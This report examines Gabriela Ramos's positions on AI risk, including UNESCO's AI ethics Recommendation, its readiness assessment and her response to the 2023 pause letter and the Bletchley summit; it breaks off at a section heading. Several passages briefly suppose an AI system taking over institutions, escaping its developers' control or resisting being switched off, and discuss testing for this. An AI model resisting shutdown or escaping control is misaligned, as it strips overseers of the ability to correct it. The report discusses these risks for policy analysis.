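# Gabriela Ramos on existential and frontier AI risk

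## Who is Gabriela Ramos, and what is the dispute over AI risk?

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat who from 2020 led work on the ethics of artificial intelligence at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. She oversaw UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) (the Recommendation), a non-binding global standard that member states adopted in November 2021 and UNESCO printed the following year. She is associated with the view that worry about a speculative AI catastrophe must not displace action on harms already happening, such as discrimination, the concentration of power and damage to people's work. Ramos appears to have said little in public about human extinction. Much of the evidence for her position therefore comes from UNESCO documents such as the Recommendation, which is weak evidence of her own views because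 193 governments approved it.

### From economic policy to AI

Ramos spent most of her career on inequality and economic diplomacy. After some years in Mexico's government, she moved to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares national policies and drafts common standards. She ran its Mexico and Latin America office from 2000 to 2006. In 2008 she became chief of staff to the OECD's Secretary-General, José Ángel Gurría, and its Sherpa to the G20 and G7. A Sherpa is the official who negotiates, before a summit, the text that leaders will sign there. The OECD's 2020 biography, *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, describes her as leading the organisation's Inclusive Growth Initiative and overseeing its work on employment, social affairs and gender.

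Her summit work had a similar focus. According to the Lancet COVID-19 Commission's *Gabriela Ramos*, she contributed to the target that G20 leaders set in Brisbane in 2014 for narrowing the gap between men and women in the workforce. The World Economic Forum's *Gabriela Ramos* lists international tax reform and a platform she launched in 2019 that brought together 40 multinational companies committed to reducing inequality. AI appears near the end of that list, with the G20's adoption of AI principles. Biographies like these tend to come from the person they describe, so they are better evidence of what Ramos worked on than of how much credit she deserves for the results.

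Her journalism follows the same order. Her author page at the commentary service Project Syndicate, *Gabriela Ramos*, lists an article on data and gender equality from January 2019 and "AI in the Common Interest", which she wrote with the economist Mariana Mazzucato in December 2022.

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed Ramos Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences in 2020. AI was one part of a portfolio that, according to the World Economic Forum, also included income inequality, gender, racism, youth, sport and the ethics of neurotechnology. In March 2025 Ramos became one of three candidates to succeed Azoulay, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025). She later withdrew, and the agency's Executive Board nominated Khaled El-Enany of Egypt that October. By April 2026 her old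 post was vacant and a colleague, Lidia Brito, was covering it, according to *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), an organisation chart from Japan's education ministry, MEXT. Ramos had left UNESCO by then and now holds research posts in AI governance.

### What the Recommendation contains

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered a standard on AI ethics in November 2019, before Ramos arrived. She took over the project with its deadline already set and saw it through to adoption on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation is therefore not her personal programme, even where its subjects match her earlier career.

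In the adopting resolution, the General Conference recommends that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis". Most of its 141 paragraphs set out what governments "should" do. States monitor their own progress, and the text provides no penalty for a state that does nothing. Governments are still bound by the human rights treaties that UNESCO cites throughout, as they were before the text was adopted.

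UNESCO had 193 member states when it adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos* says 194 nations adopted it, but that is UNESCO's later membership, the figure given in the French Foreign Ministry's *UNESCO* (2025). The extra country is the United States, whose government has the most direct authority over most of the leading AI companies because they are based there. It was outside UNESCO in 2021 and took no part in adopting the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave again on 31 December 2026, as EFE reported in El Venezolano Houston's *EE UU anuncia su retirada de la Unesco a fines de 2026*.

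The text starts from four values: human rights and dignity, the flourishing of the environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then sets out ten principles. Some, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, are familiar from other codes of AI ethics. Less common ones include public literacy about AI and a proportionality rule, under which the use of AI must not exceed what a legitimate aim requires.

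Eleven policy areas then set out what governments should do to apply the principles. States should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, set aside public money for women's participation in the digital economy, and support workers whose jobs are at risk, including with a safety net for those who cannot retrain. They should prevent monopolies in data, research and technology. They should refuse to give AI systems legal personality, so that responsibility always rests with a person or an organisation.

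The member states went further than general advice on a few uses of AI. Under paragraph 26, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", with no exceptions. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse according to the score. The position on life-and-death decisions is less strict. Under paragraph 36, these should not be ceded to AI systems "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions that the text does not list. The member states also agreed that a human should make the final decision when it may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

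The principle on safety and security is one short paragraph. It defines safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack", and calls for preventing and eliminating both over the whole life of a system, from research to disposal. The only remedy it offers is privacy-protecting access to good datasets for training and validating models. In paragraph 64, which is more ambitious, UNESCO calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and for continuing research into the safety and security risks of AI.

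### Does it address catastrophe?

People on every side of the dispute over AI risk use its terms loosely, so they need defining. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, for example because an AI system takes over the institutions people depend on and can never be switched off. Catastrophic risk is the broader risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, whether or not humanity survives. An example is a group using an AI model to help it build a pathogen that kills millions.

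Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Present harms are the harms that AI systems already cause. UNESCO (2025), in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, gives a modest example from Senegal, where farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in rural areas and in local languages. Frontier models can cause present harms too, for example by discriminating against job applicants.

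By these definitions, the Recommendation does not address catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The word "existential" occurs once, in paragraph 17, where it describes humanity's need for healthy ecosystems.

A few passages come close to addressing existential risk. Paragraph 2 covers the long term, when AI systems "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", but it concerns dignity and self-understanding and does not mention survival. Paragraph 24 opposes anything in the life of an AI system that would "threaten the coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment". Read literally, that covers extinction, but the passage is about solidarity and peaceful societies, and nothing later in the text builds on the phrase. Paragraph 36 reserves for humans the decision to cede control "in limited contexts". That concerns people choosing to rely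 on a machine, whereas the existential worry is about a machine taking control without being given it.

This is partly because governments adopted the text a year before ChatGPT appeared, when general-purpose models were a specialist subject. But researchers had already been writing about extinction from AI for years, and the negotiators could have named it. They chose broad language instead. The opening paragraph covers "known and unknown impacts", and one of the objectives is to protect the interests of present and future generations.

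A government worried about catastrophe could make some use of this text. Paragraph 64 would support safety standards for frontier models, and paragraph 51 calls for broad testing of risky systems before they reach the market. That testing is required only when a system poses a potential risk to human rights, so the government would have to base its case on something like the right to life. It would also find no guidance on which dangerous capabilities to test for or what to do with a model that fails. This is an inference from the wording, and neither Ramos nor UNESCO makes the argument in the text.

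### How countries assess themselves

UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary, and the agency's main means of getting governments to act on it is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a country uses to judge how prepared it is to implement the Recommendation. Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation required UNESCO to create the questionnaire. UNESCO's staff drafted the questions, a group of more than 20 outside experts revised them, and the agency launched the method in Prague in December 2022. In the foreword she signed to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), Ramos writes that AI in its current form "reproduces and amplifies many of the social challenges we face" and that self-regulation by companies is insufficient, but she does not mention catastrophe.

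The questions fall under five headings: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some need a written answer. Does the government tell people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them? Does the national AI strategy, if there is one, have a budget? Can a court demand information about how a system works? Others need a number, such as the gap in internet use between urban and rural areas, the share of people with electricity, the distance to the nearest data centre, or the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per capita (Kaggle is a website for data science competitions).

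An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, supported by a national team from UNESCO, government ministries, universities, civil society and business. They gather the answers, present a draft at a workshop, and publish a country report with a roadmap of the institutions and laws the country needs to create or strengthen. UNESCO does not rank the countries, and a government can ask to repeat the assessment to track its progress.

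By November 2025 the assessment was under way in more than 70 countries, according to UNESCO; the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now puts the figure above 80. Outside donors, including the Japanese government, the European Commission and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, pay for many of these assessments. The findings are mostly about basic capacity. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, 15% of the population had basic computer skills, compared with about 44% globally. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found no finalised national AI strategy and some fragmentation among institutions.

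These facts are useful to a ministry planning its budget. The number of participating countries measures reach, but not whether a government changed anything after its report came out.

No question in the methodology concerns catastrophic risk or frontier models. The closest mention is in a footnote to a question about technical standards, which includes a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems in a long list. There is a practical reason to leave out questions about supervising companies that train frontier models, because few of these countries are likely to host one and most answers would be blank. But a country can be exposed to a danger that it does not produce. An engineered pathogen would cross borders, so a readiness assessment could reasonably ask whether a health ministry has planned for one. UNESCO's tool finds gaps in inclusion and public administration, which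 is what it was built to do.

### The dispute

The disagreement over AI risk is largely about what governments should do first. One side wants them to focus on preventing the gravest possible outcomes. It argues that extinction can't be reversed and that waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The other side wants laws and funding to address documented harms first. It argues that these harms have identifiable victims and that courts and regulators can act on them now, while rules written for predicted harms may not fit what happens. The dispute became public in 2023, when two open letters about advanced AI appeared and the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. Ramos's work at UNESCO deals with documented harms, with attention to discrimination, jobs and unequal access.

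Many people hold both views without contradiction. A person can support safety tests for frontier models and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to software. In July 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, mentioned AI's power to transform work, sway elections and "tilt the balance of security" in a single sentence, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI is Developing Faster than Rules Can Keep Up* (2026). This falls well short of a warning about extinction, but it lists documented and prospective dangers together. The two sets of concerns conflict only if attention or resources for catastrophic risk are taken away from present harms. The claim that this happens, known as the displacement claim, is a factual one.

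## Which harms does Ramos put first, and why?

Ramos does not seem to have published a ranking of AI's harms, so her priorities have to be inferred from what she raises most often. Between December 2022 and June 2025, she talked mostly about discrimination, followed by the concentration of AI in a few companies and two countries. She mentions inequality very often, but usually as a result of discrimination or concentration. She says less about jobs than her years overseeing employment policy at the OECD would suggest.

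### Discrimination

In February 2024, Arévalo, a journalist at the news agency EFE, asked Ramos whether AI was making societies fairer. Ramos said no. She said AI systems generally reproduce known discrimination because of the data developers use, the algorithms they write and the way they train them.

She explained the mechanism most fully on 21 December 2022, in an interview printed in a journalism student's dissertation, *La Inteligencia Artificial en los medios periodísticos* (López Blanco, 2023). Her example is a bank that wants to lend to people who repay, so it has a computer learn the pattern of a good payer from its customer records. If the records cover only people who earned enough to save, the bank may turn away women or people of colour, without anyone there intending it, because few of them were in the data. Ramos gives the same explanation for why some facial recognition systems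 fail on Black women. The algorithm isn't racist, she says, but its developers trained it without pictures of Black women.

Ramos and Mazzucato (2022) added three examples a few days later in *AI in the common interest*: an experiment in which robots became "overtly racist and sexist", algorithms for managing welfare benefits that may discriminate against families in need, and governments that use facial recognition to monitor political dissent. The examples differ in strength, since the robots were in an experiment and the welfare harm is only a possibility, while the surveillance was already happening. Biased data does not explain the surveillance, because a government that tracks its opponents is using the technology as intended, and a more accurate system would harm those opponents more. That harm calls for a ban, which UNESCO's member states recommended for mass surveillance in 2021.

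Ramos told Research Professional News that there were "thousands of examples" of harm from AI, including severe gender bias. That is plausible, but she rarely says how many people were affected. The most precise figures she has offered on discrimination cover cases reported in the media, not the effects of AI. In *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (Ramos, 2025), she told the journal Development Cooperation Review that 38% of these cases were about race and 33% about gender, and that 40% of incidents were systemic rather than the acts of individuals. UNESCO got those figures by using AI to analyse news coverage. They are relevant to her argument because they describe the kind of society that AI developers get their data from, but they can't show how much discrimination AI has added.

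### Concentration of investment and power

Ramos and Mazzucato wrote that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. Márquez (2023), in *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco*, reported that Ramos repeated the figure at a film festival in Guanajuato in August 2023. At other times she has given the two countries' share of AI development, which is a different measure. She put it at almost 75% in the December 2022 interview, at 80% in a lecture at Mexico's national university that Montalván (2023), in *Inteligencia Artificial*, reported the following spring, and at more than 80% to EFE in 2024. She did not explain how she counted development. The investment figure is firmer because its measure and period are defined, although the period ends a year before ChatGPT came out.

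Her objection to this concentration is partly about who builds the systems. In the Mexican lecture she said that English-speaking men from the global north do 80–85% of the development, and she told EFE that women make up barely 20% of the sector's workers. She sees this as the source of AI's unequal results, but her own bank example suggests that the data matter more. A mixed team using the same records would train much the same system, though it might be more likely to notice what was missing.

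The stronger objection is about dependence. Ramos said in the lecture that governments buy AI platforms from private companies, and so those companies end up organising health, education and financial systems. She and Mazzucato add that taxpayers have helped to fund AI while a few owners collect the returns, and that governments have contracted out so much work that they struggle to build their own expertise. Ramos also raised the possibility at the seventh Paris Peace Forum that AI would widen global inequality because so few countries develop it, according to GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*.

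By 2025 she had softened the claim about companies. In *From code to cooperation*, published in the Mail & Guardian in June 2025, she said that falling costs and open-source models had "democratised access", and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown foundational AI to be "no longer exclusive to Big Tech". Her slides for a talk during her campaign to lead UNESCO, *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, also list cheaper computing and increasingly open models among recent trends. Mazzucato was more careful, writing in an article carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles that it was "too early to tell" whether DeepSeek's breakthrough would restructure the market.

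Mazzucato's caution seems right, because anyone who runs an open model at scale still needs chips and data centres, and a few companies control most of those. DeepSeek is also Chinese, so its success doesn't reduce the share held by China and the United States.

### Work and inequality

Ramos offers little detail on how AI affects work. In December 2022 she mentioned automation and the future of work only in passing, as areas that the Recommendation covers. She was most specific at the Guanajuato festival, where she warned that AI-generated films could infringe the rights of actors, producers and others in the industry if nobody asked for their consent. This is a labour issue, but it concerns the ownership of people's work more than job losses.

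In the 2025 interview she cited inequality, precarity and unemployment, especially among the young, to explain why people distrust institutions, but she did not blame AI for these problems. She does not estimate in any of these interviews and articles how many jobs AI has destroyed or will destroy. Her argument about inequality is mostly about access and ownership, with a few firms and countries collecting the gains while everyone else buys the product. She described "Who wins? Who loses?" as the questions that ethics should ask.

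### The reasoning

Her case for acting on these harms has four steps:

1. AI systems already harm people, and there is evidence of it.
2. The harms follow from choices about design, data and ownership.
3. Governments already have tools to influence those choices.
4. Governments should therefore use the tools now.

Ramos states each step somewhere, most of them in the EFE interview, but the single argument is this report's reconstruction. Her claim about choices is explicit for design and data, as in the bank example, but looser for ownership. She told EFE that a small group of multinationals was part of the reason AI perpetuates inequality, but she did not trace a particular harm to a particular owner's decision.

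Ramos told Schenker in *Interview Of The Week* that "We have the means and the tools" to make emerging technologies work for people. She was more concrete with EFE, saying that governments can't inspect every developer but can write rules against biased algorithms, train officials to supervise AI, and refuse to buy systems that discriminate. She put government purchasing at about 12% of a country's GDP. That figure covers everything a state buys, including roads and vaccines, so it overstates the leverage over AI companies. A ministry that buys a lot of hiring software can probably get its supplier to change the product, but a small country that wants access to a frontier model has much less to bargain with.

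Ramos says a Chilean minister used UNESCO's readiness assessment and found significant gaps in the country's data privacy laws, which Chile then reformed. But in the same interview she conceded, "Maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms". She and Mazzucato also argue that governments have contracted out their expertise. If so, many governments have legal powers but lack the staff to use them.

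She also has to answer governments that fear regulation will cost them investment. In December 2022 she said this was untrue and pointed to Europe's new digital laws. Those laws show that a large market is willing to regulate, but not that it does so without losing investment.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that governments should act on present harms. Putting catastrophic risk second would need another premise, such as that governments cannot do both, or that harms without a track record deserve less weight. Ramos supplies neither in the article with Mazzucato, the EFE interview or her 2025 pieces. Her UNESCO colleague Dafna Feinholz comes closer in *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA* (2024), where she urges readers to learn about AI's "true risks" instead of treating it as human, and begins with the misuse of personal data.

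One argument for precaution in the article with Mazzucato, however, applies more strongly to a catastrophe than to a biased lending system, which a bank can correct. Ramos and Mazzucato recall that taxpayers had to come to the rescue after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. They warn that stepping in afterwards may not work for AI, since developers are often surprised by the power of what they build.

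In the December 2022 interview, Ramos set aside deliberate misuse because the authorities already prosecute criminal uses of technology, and concentrated on unintended harm. Her focus therefore excludes catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to build a pathogen, where prosecution would come after the deaths. It still covers an AI system that escapes its developers' control, because that would be an unintended result of how they built it.

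### The comparison with medicines

After interviewing Ramos in April 2023, the journalist González Pascual summarised her view: technology, like medicines, should have to pass quality standards before it goes on sale. Ramos later expanded on this. At Guanajuato she called for an ethical impact assessment before launch and said ChatGPT's developer had released it without establishing whether it was secure enough. She told EFE that the evaluator should be someone outside the development team, with "new eyes", who can question even the assumptions behind the algorithm.

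The comparison is easiest to apply to a system that screens job applicants. An outside evaluator would first ask whose careers the developer used to teach the system what a good candidate looks like, and then test it. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply, and the system shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women, the women's rate of 12% is three-fifths of the men's 20%. A 1978 US guideline treated any ratio below four-fifths as evidence of a problem. Ramos names no threshold, but under a rule like that the developer would have to justify the gap or fix it before selling the system.

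Once the system is in use, a rejected applicant has a right to know that AI made the decision and why, Ramos said in December 2022, and the company must explain how it built the algorithm. Companies tend to reply that their code is a trade secret. Ramos compares this with bank secrecy. Nobody may look through a customer's account without cause, but a bank has to act if it suspects tax evasion or money laundering. A company would likewise have to show investigators its code if there were evidence of harm, but would not have to publish it. The person harmed would then get compensation.

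To apply Ramos's rule to a frontier model, an evaluator can give the model the same 2,000 applications and check for the same gap. But drug regulators look for rare fatal side effects as well as common ones, and a small risk of death can keep a medicine off the market. An evaluator who took the comparison seriously would therefore also test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and whether it would resist being switched off. Ramos does not draw this conclusion in the interviews, but it follows from her rule. The case for testing beforehand is also stronger here than in hiring, because compensation can help a rejected applicant but cannot undo mass casualties.

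The comparison is weaker on the question of what the evaluator should test. A regulator approves a medicine for a particular condition, at a particular dose, and a trial can measure whether patients with that condition get better. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses. The same model may draft contracts, tutor children and rank job applicants, and passing a test in one of these is weak evidence of how it will perform in the others. Doctors do sometimes prescribe medicines for conditions the regulator never considered, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. Unlike a pill, a model also keeps changing after release, as developers update it and connect it to new tools.

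Four months earlier, Ramos had compared AI to electricity, which people can use for good or ill. Regulators set standards for appliances, power stations and wiring rather than approving each use of electricity. Under that approach, a government would test the hiring system as an appliance and the frontier model as part of the supply, checking the model for dangerous capabilities however the customer planned to use it. The electricity comparison fits general-purpose AI better than the medicine one, and it still requires testing for catastrophic risk.

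Timing is a problem under either comparison. A rule that applies at the point of sale misses models that a company uses only internally or that thieves steal before release. A regulator can order a bad medicine off the shelves, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The openness that Ramos welcomed in 2025 as a check on Big Tech therefore makes it more important to find dangerous capabilities before release.

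## How did Ramos respond to the 2023 letters and to Bletchley?

Ramos opposed the first letter's proposed pause in an article of her own several months later. UNESCO's official reply took no position on the pause. Before and after the Bletchley summit that November, her public statements were mainly about discrimination, inequality and the need for governments to regulate.

### The pause letter and UNESCO's reply

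The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the letter, dated 22 March, the signatories asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

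The signatories were concerned about more than extinction. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, and build minds that might replace humans. They also wanted dedicated AI regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to cope with its effects on democracy and the economy. UNESCO could have endorsed much of this without accepting any claim about extinction.

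UNESCO replied on 30 March with a press release, which Allinson (2023) reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence*, on a robotics news site. The agency called on countries to implement the Recommendation in full immediately, and said that it "provides all the necessary safeguards". The only person quoted is Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, who said it was "high time" for national strategies and regulations. Fox News also quoted Azoulay in its report on the reply. Ramos ran the UNESCO department responsible for AI ethics and may well have contributed to the press release, but it does not name her.

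UNESCO responded to the letter by promoting its existing standard. It neither joined the call for a pause nor argued against it. Its list of concerns began with discrimination and stereotyping and went on to disinformation, privacy and environmental rights, but did not mention losing control of AI.

The claim about safeguards was too strong, because the Recommendation is voluntary and gives no guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities. UNESCO was more justified in saying that industry could not regulate itself, since the signatories had appealed to the labs first. But they had also asked for outside auditors and, if necessary, a government moratorium.

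### Ramos's interviews that spring

In April 2023 Ramos told González Pascual that the question was not whether to regulate AI but how. She said the same at the Guanajuato film festival in August, according to the trade outlet PRODU. She was answering people who want no regulation. The signatories of the pause letter wanted more regulation, so the remark does not show that she disagreed with them.

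In an interview with Mexico's national bioethics commission, CONBIOÉTICA (2023), from about the same month, Ramos complained that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 without the ethical impact assessment that UNESCO recommends. A UNESCO study had found that ChatGPT did not meet the Recommendation's provisions on transparency and accountability. As examples of what goes wrong without such checks, Ramos cited systems that misjudge who qualifies for a job or a benefit, facial recognition that identifies the wrong person, and a chatbot that "hallucinates" false information.

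Her complaint weakens UNESCO's claim of the month before. If OpenAI could ignore the Recommendation twice in five months, the text did not provide the necessary safeguards, at least not ones that bound the company. Ramos came close to admitting this in a lecture at Mexico's national university that spring. She said there was no solid international framework to ensure that decisions made with AI were well informed and well designed, according to the Programa Universitario de Bioética's *Gaceta PUB* (2023). She then presented the Recommendation, so she may have meant that no framework was binding.

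CONBIOÉTICA also asked her an open question about the future of AI. She replied that its capabilities might keep growing exponentially and that its future would be "the one we decide to build". She then talked about climate change, farming, transport and the risk of wider social gaps. The commission's editorial in the same issue cited the philosopher Hans Jonas on preserving humanity's existence, but the commission did not ask her about that subject in any of its eight questions. Ramos did not raise it herself or mention the pause letter. That suggests catastrophe was not at the front of her mind, but it is weak evidence that she thought the risk was small.

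The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ramos does not appear to have commented on the statement.

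### "We do not need a pause"

The clearest evidence of Ramos's view of the pause is *Governing GenAI for all and for good* (Ramos, 2023), an article she wrote for the July–September 2023 issue of an Indian journal, with a note that her views were personal. After recalling the open letters and UNESCO's reply, she wrote "We do not need a pause", a sentence that the reply did not contain. She wrote that governments should instead "redouble efforts" to shape technological development so that it is inclusive and fair. She put this under a heading about fighting "AI pauses" and myths about regulation.

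Even so, she agreed with a good deal of what the signatories wanted:

| Request in the pause letter | Ramos's position in the article |
|---|---|
| Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Against |
| Create regulators dedicated to AI | For, and open to giving them the power to license AI |
| Have outsiders audit and certify AI systems | For testing before release |
| Make developers liable for harm | For |
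| Track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | None stated |
| Spend public money on technical safety research | None stated, but wants public investment in skills |

Ramos compares AI to medicines, and her model for a licensing agency is the US Food and Drug Administration. A licence would be a stronger control than a six-month pause in one respect, because it would have no end date. But the signatories wanted to stop the training, while she wants the tests done before a company launches a product, so her rule would not cover a model that never goes on sale.

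Ramos gives little argument for rejecting the pause. The signatories asked for both a pause and faster regulation, so the second is not an alternative to the first. Her account of the problem also supports their case. She writes that regulators are far behind the market, that companies and countries are in a "frantic technological race", and that problems are often discovered only after release. A pause would have given regulators some time to catch up.

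She even rejects a standard objection to a pause, that restraint is useless because other developers will replace those who stop. In a rather tangled sentence, she likens this to claims about chemical and biological weapons and says that regulation has generally worked for them. She is arguing that governments can control a technology many people think is uncontrollable. She does not suggest that AI could kill on the same scale.

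She could have raised better objections. Most governments cannot pass a law in six months, let alone hire the people to enforce it. A voluntary halt would also have relied on companies she did not trust to regulate themselves, and any one of them could have gained by cheating.

Ramos describes the letters as coming from "tech industry leaders", which makes the pause letter look more like an industry proposal than it was. Elon Musk and several other executives signed it, but most of the prominent signatories listed with it were academics. They included Bengio, who runs a research institute in Montreal, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Ramos cites in the same article on why governments should invest in their own expertise.

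She also repeats UNESCO's claim about safeguards more specifically, writing that its framework "provides the necessary guarantees" for the most advanced models. As evidence, she says that countries are using it, but this does not show that guarantees are in place. Her article gives the number of countries as "nearly 30" in one place and "more than 30" in another, while in March UNESCO had counted more than 40 working with it on AI.

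Ramos reports that UNESCO had examined the new models and found three main challenges: the fairness and verifiability of what they produce, their effect on jobs, and their environmental impact. She discusses work in more detail than in her interviews of the period. She notes that these models can take over reasoning and writing, whereas earlier automation affected mostly low- and middle-skilled tasks, and that developers often rely on poorly treated "ghost workers" in low-income countries to train them. She doesn't say whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developers' control, though she calls for testing AI for "safety and trustworthiness", which is broad enough to include both.

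### Bletchley

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not mention extinction. They thought such harm could come from deliberate misuse or from a failure to control a model, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

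The declaration also covers most of UNESCO's subjects. In a list near the beginning, the governments agreed that human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and the mitigation of bias all needed attention. But the plan of work at the end is about safety, so a UNESCO delegate could have agreed with the whole declaration and still concluded that the follow-up was about other subjects. The governments planned to identify the risks they shared, build a scientific understanding of them (which led to the International AI Safety Report) and develop policies such as safety testing.

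The British government's list of participating organisations included UNESCO but did not name individuals, so it does not show whether Ramos attended. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and told the summit that oversight of AI should be based on the principles of the UN Charter and full respect for human rights, according to UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). He thus treated human rights as part of the discussion of frontier AI.

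Ramos does not seem to have made a public statement about the summit. Later that month UNESCO held a press briefing for the second anniversary of the Recommendation, where it urged governments to regulate AI faster. In the announcement, which ITEdgeNews carried, UNESCO promised a panel of experts without naming them and warned about bias, discrimination and threats to fundamental freedoms. The announcement did not mention frontier AI or the declaration governments had agreed at the summit.

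### Kranj and Geneva

At UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024, Ramos told Arévalo that the "great ethical dilemma" of AI was whether it was helping to build fairer, more equal and more sustainable societies. The governments at Bletchley had been asking whether the most capable models were safe. Both questions are reasonable, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it could treat all users equally and still give them working instructions for making a pathogen.

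UNESCO was launching an online observatory at the forum to show what governments were doing about AI ethics. Ramos described it as a kind of mirror for looking "beyond grand declarations". She did not mention the Bletchley summit, held three months earlier. Her remark could be read as a criticism of it, but it applies just as well to UNESCO's own Recommendation.

At Kranj, Ramos proposed "a kind of black box" for AI systems, so that when something went wrong investigators could find out which data and algorithms the developer had used. This would help explain an accident with a frontier model as much as a biased hiring decision. It would be less useful for preventing such an accident, because training data is a poor guide to what a large model can do, and developers usually have to test the model to find out.

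Eight technology companies also agreed at Kranj to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's *AI Ethics* describes their commitment to guarantee human rights in how they design, develop, buy and sell AI. The eight included some large suppliers and users of AI, such as Microsoft, but not most of the companies whose models had worried the governments at Bletchley, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

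Ramos spoke in even more general terms in Geneva that May, at an event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* reports that Ramos and the agency's Tomas Lamanauskas stressed the need for responsible AI frameworks and for global governance that keeps pace with technology. Ramos, by then co-chair of the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, also praised the event for bringing international institutions together. A week earlier, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies had promised to define levels of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. Ramos's remarks in Geneva don't conflict with that promise, but they contain no comparable detail.

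### Since 2025

Ramos's presentation during her 2025 campaign to lead UNESCO was about investment, innovation and inclusion, but its slides show that she was following the technology. They list AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, among the recent trends, along with models that had become too capable for the tests used to measure them. Both developments worry people who work on frontier safety, because an agent can do more damage than a chatbot and a test that every model passes can't detect a new danger.

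Her article in the Mail & Guardian that June opens with two possible futures: one in which technology helps to cure diseases and widen access to public services, and another in which it deepens inequality, automates discrimination and erodes democratic values, all of which people could still reverse. A month later, students at Oxford's school of government interviewed her in the Oxford Policy Pod's *Shaping the AI we want* (2025) about AI as a question for society as well as for technologists. She had made the same point in her Mexican lecture two years before.

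After Ramos withdrew from the race, the General Conference elected Khaled El-Enany in November 2025. She has since moved closer to the institutions that study frontier AI. The World Economic Forum lists her as a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, including the security of frontier models and controls on AI chips. She is also a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which combines technical and policy research on questions such as how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

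In these posts, Ramos probably meets arguments about catastrophic risk more often than she did at UNESCO, but her appointments do not show that she accepts those arguments. Research institutes often appoint former officials for their negotiating experience and government contacts, and both bodies study international agreements, which she knows well.

Her other work suggests that her priorities have stayed the same. Since 2024 she has co-chaired a task force that wants companies to disclose more about their effects on inequality, and she contributed the chapter on economics to a recent book on the AI revolution.

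## Does attention to catastrophic risk displace present harms?

Talk of extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about present harms. It is much less clear whether such talk takes lawmakers' time, money or staff away from those harms, because there is very little data.

### Three versions of the claim

The displacement claim can be about public attention, lawmakers' time, or money and staff. People who read about extinction might worry less about discrimination or surveillance. A parliament might draft a bill on frontier AI and never get to one on hiring software. Funders and researchers might move from studying bias to studying loss of control. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a foundation can redirect its grants without voters noticing.

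Ramos does not appear to have made any version of the displacement claim, and her case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on it. A biased lending system would be worth correcting even if nobody worried about extinction. But she would need something like the displacement claim to argue that governments should put catastrophic risk second. In that argument, the displacement of lawmakers' time, money and staff would matter most, because governments would have to carry out her remedies. The displacement of public attention would matter only as far as it changed what governments did.

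### The case for displacement

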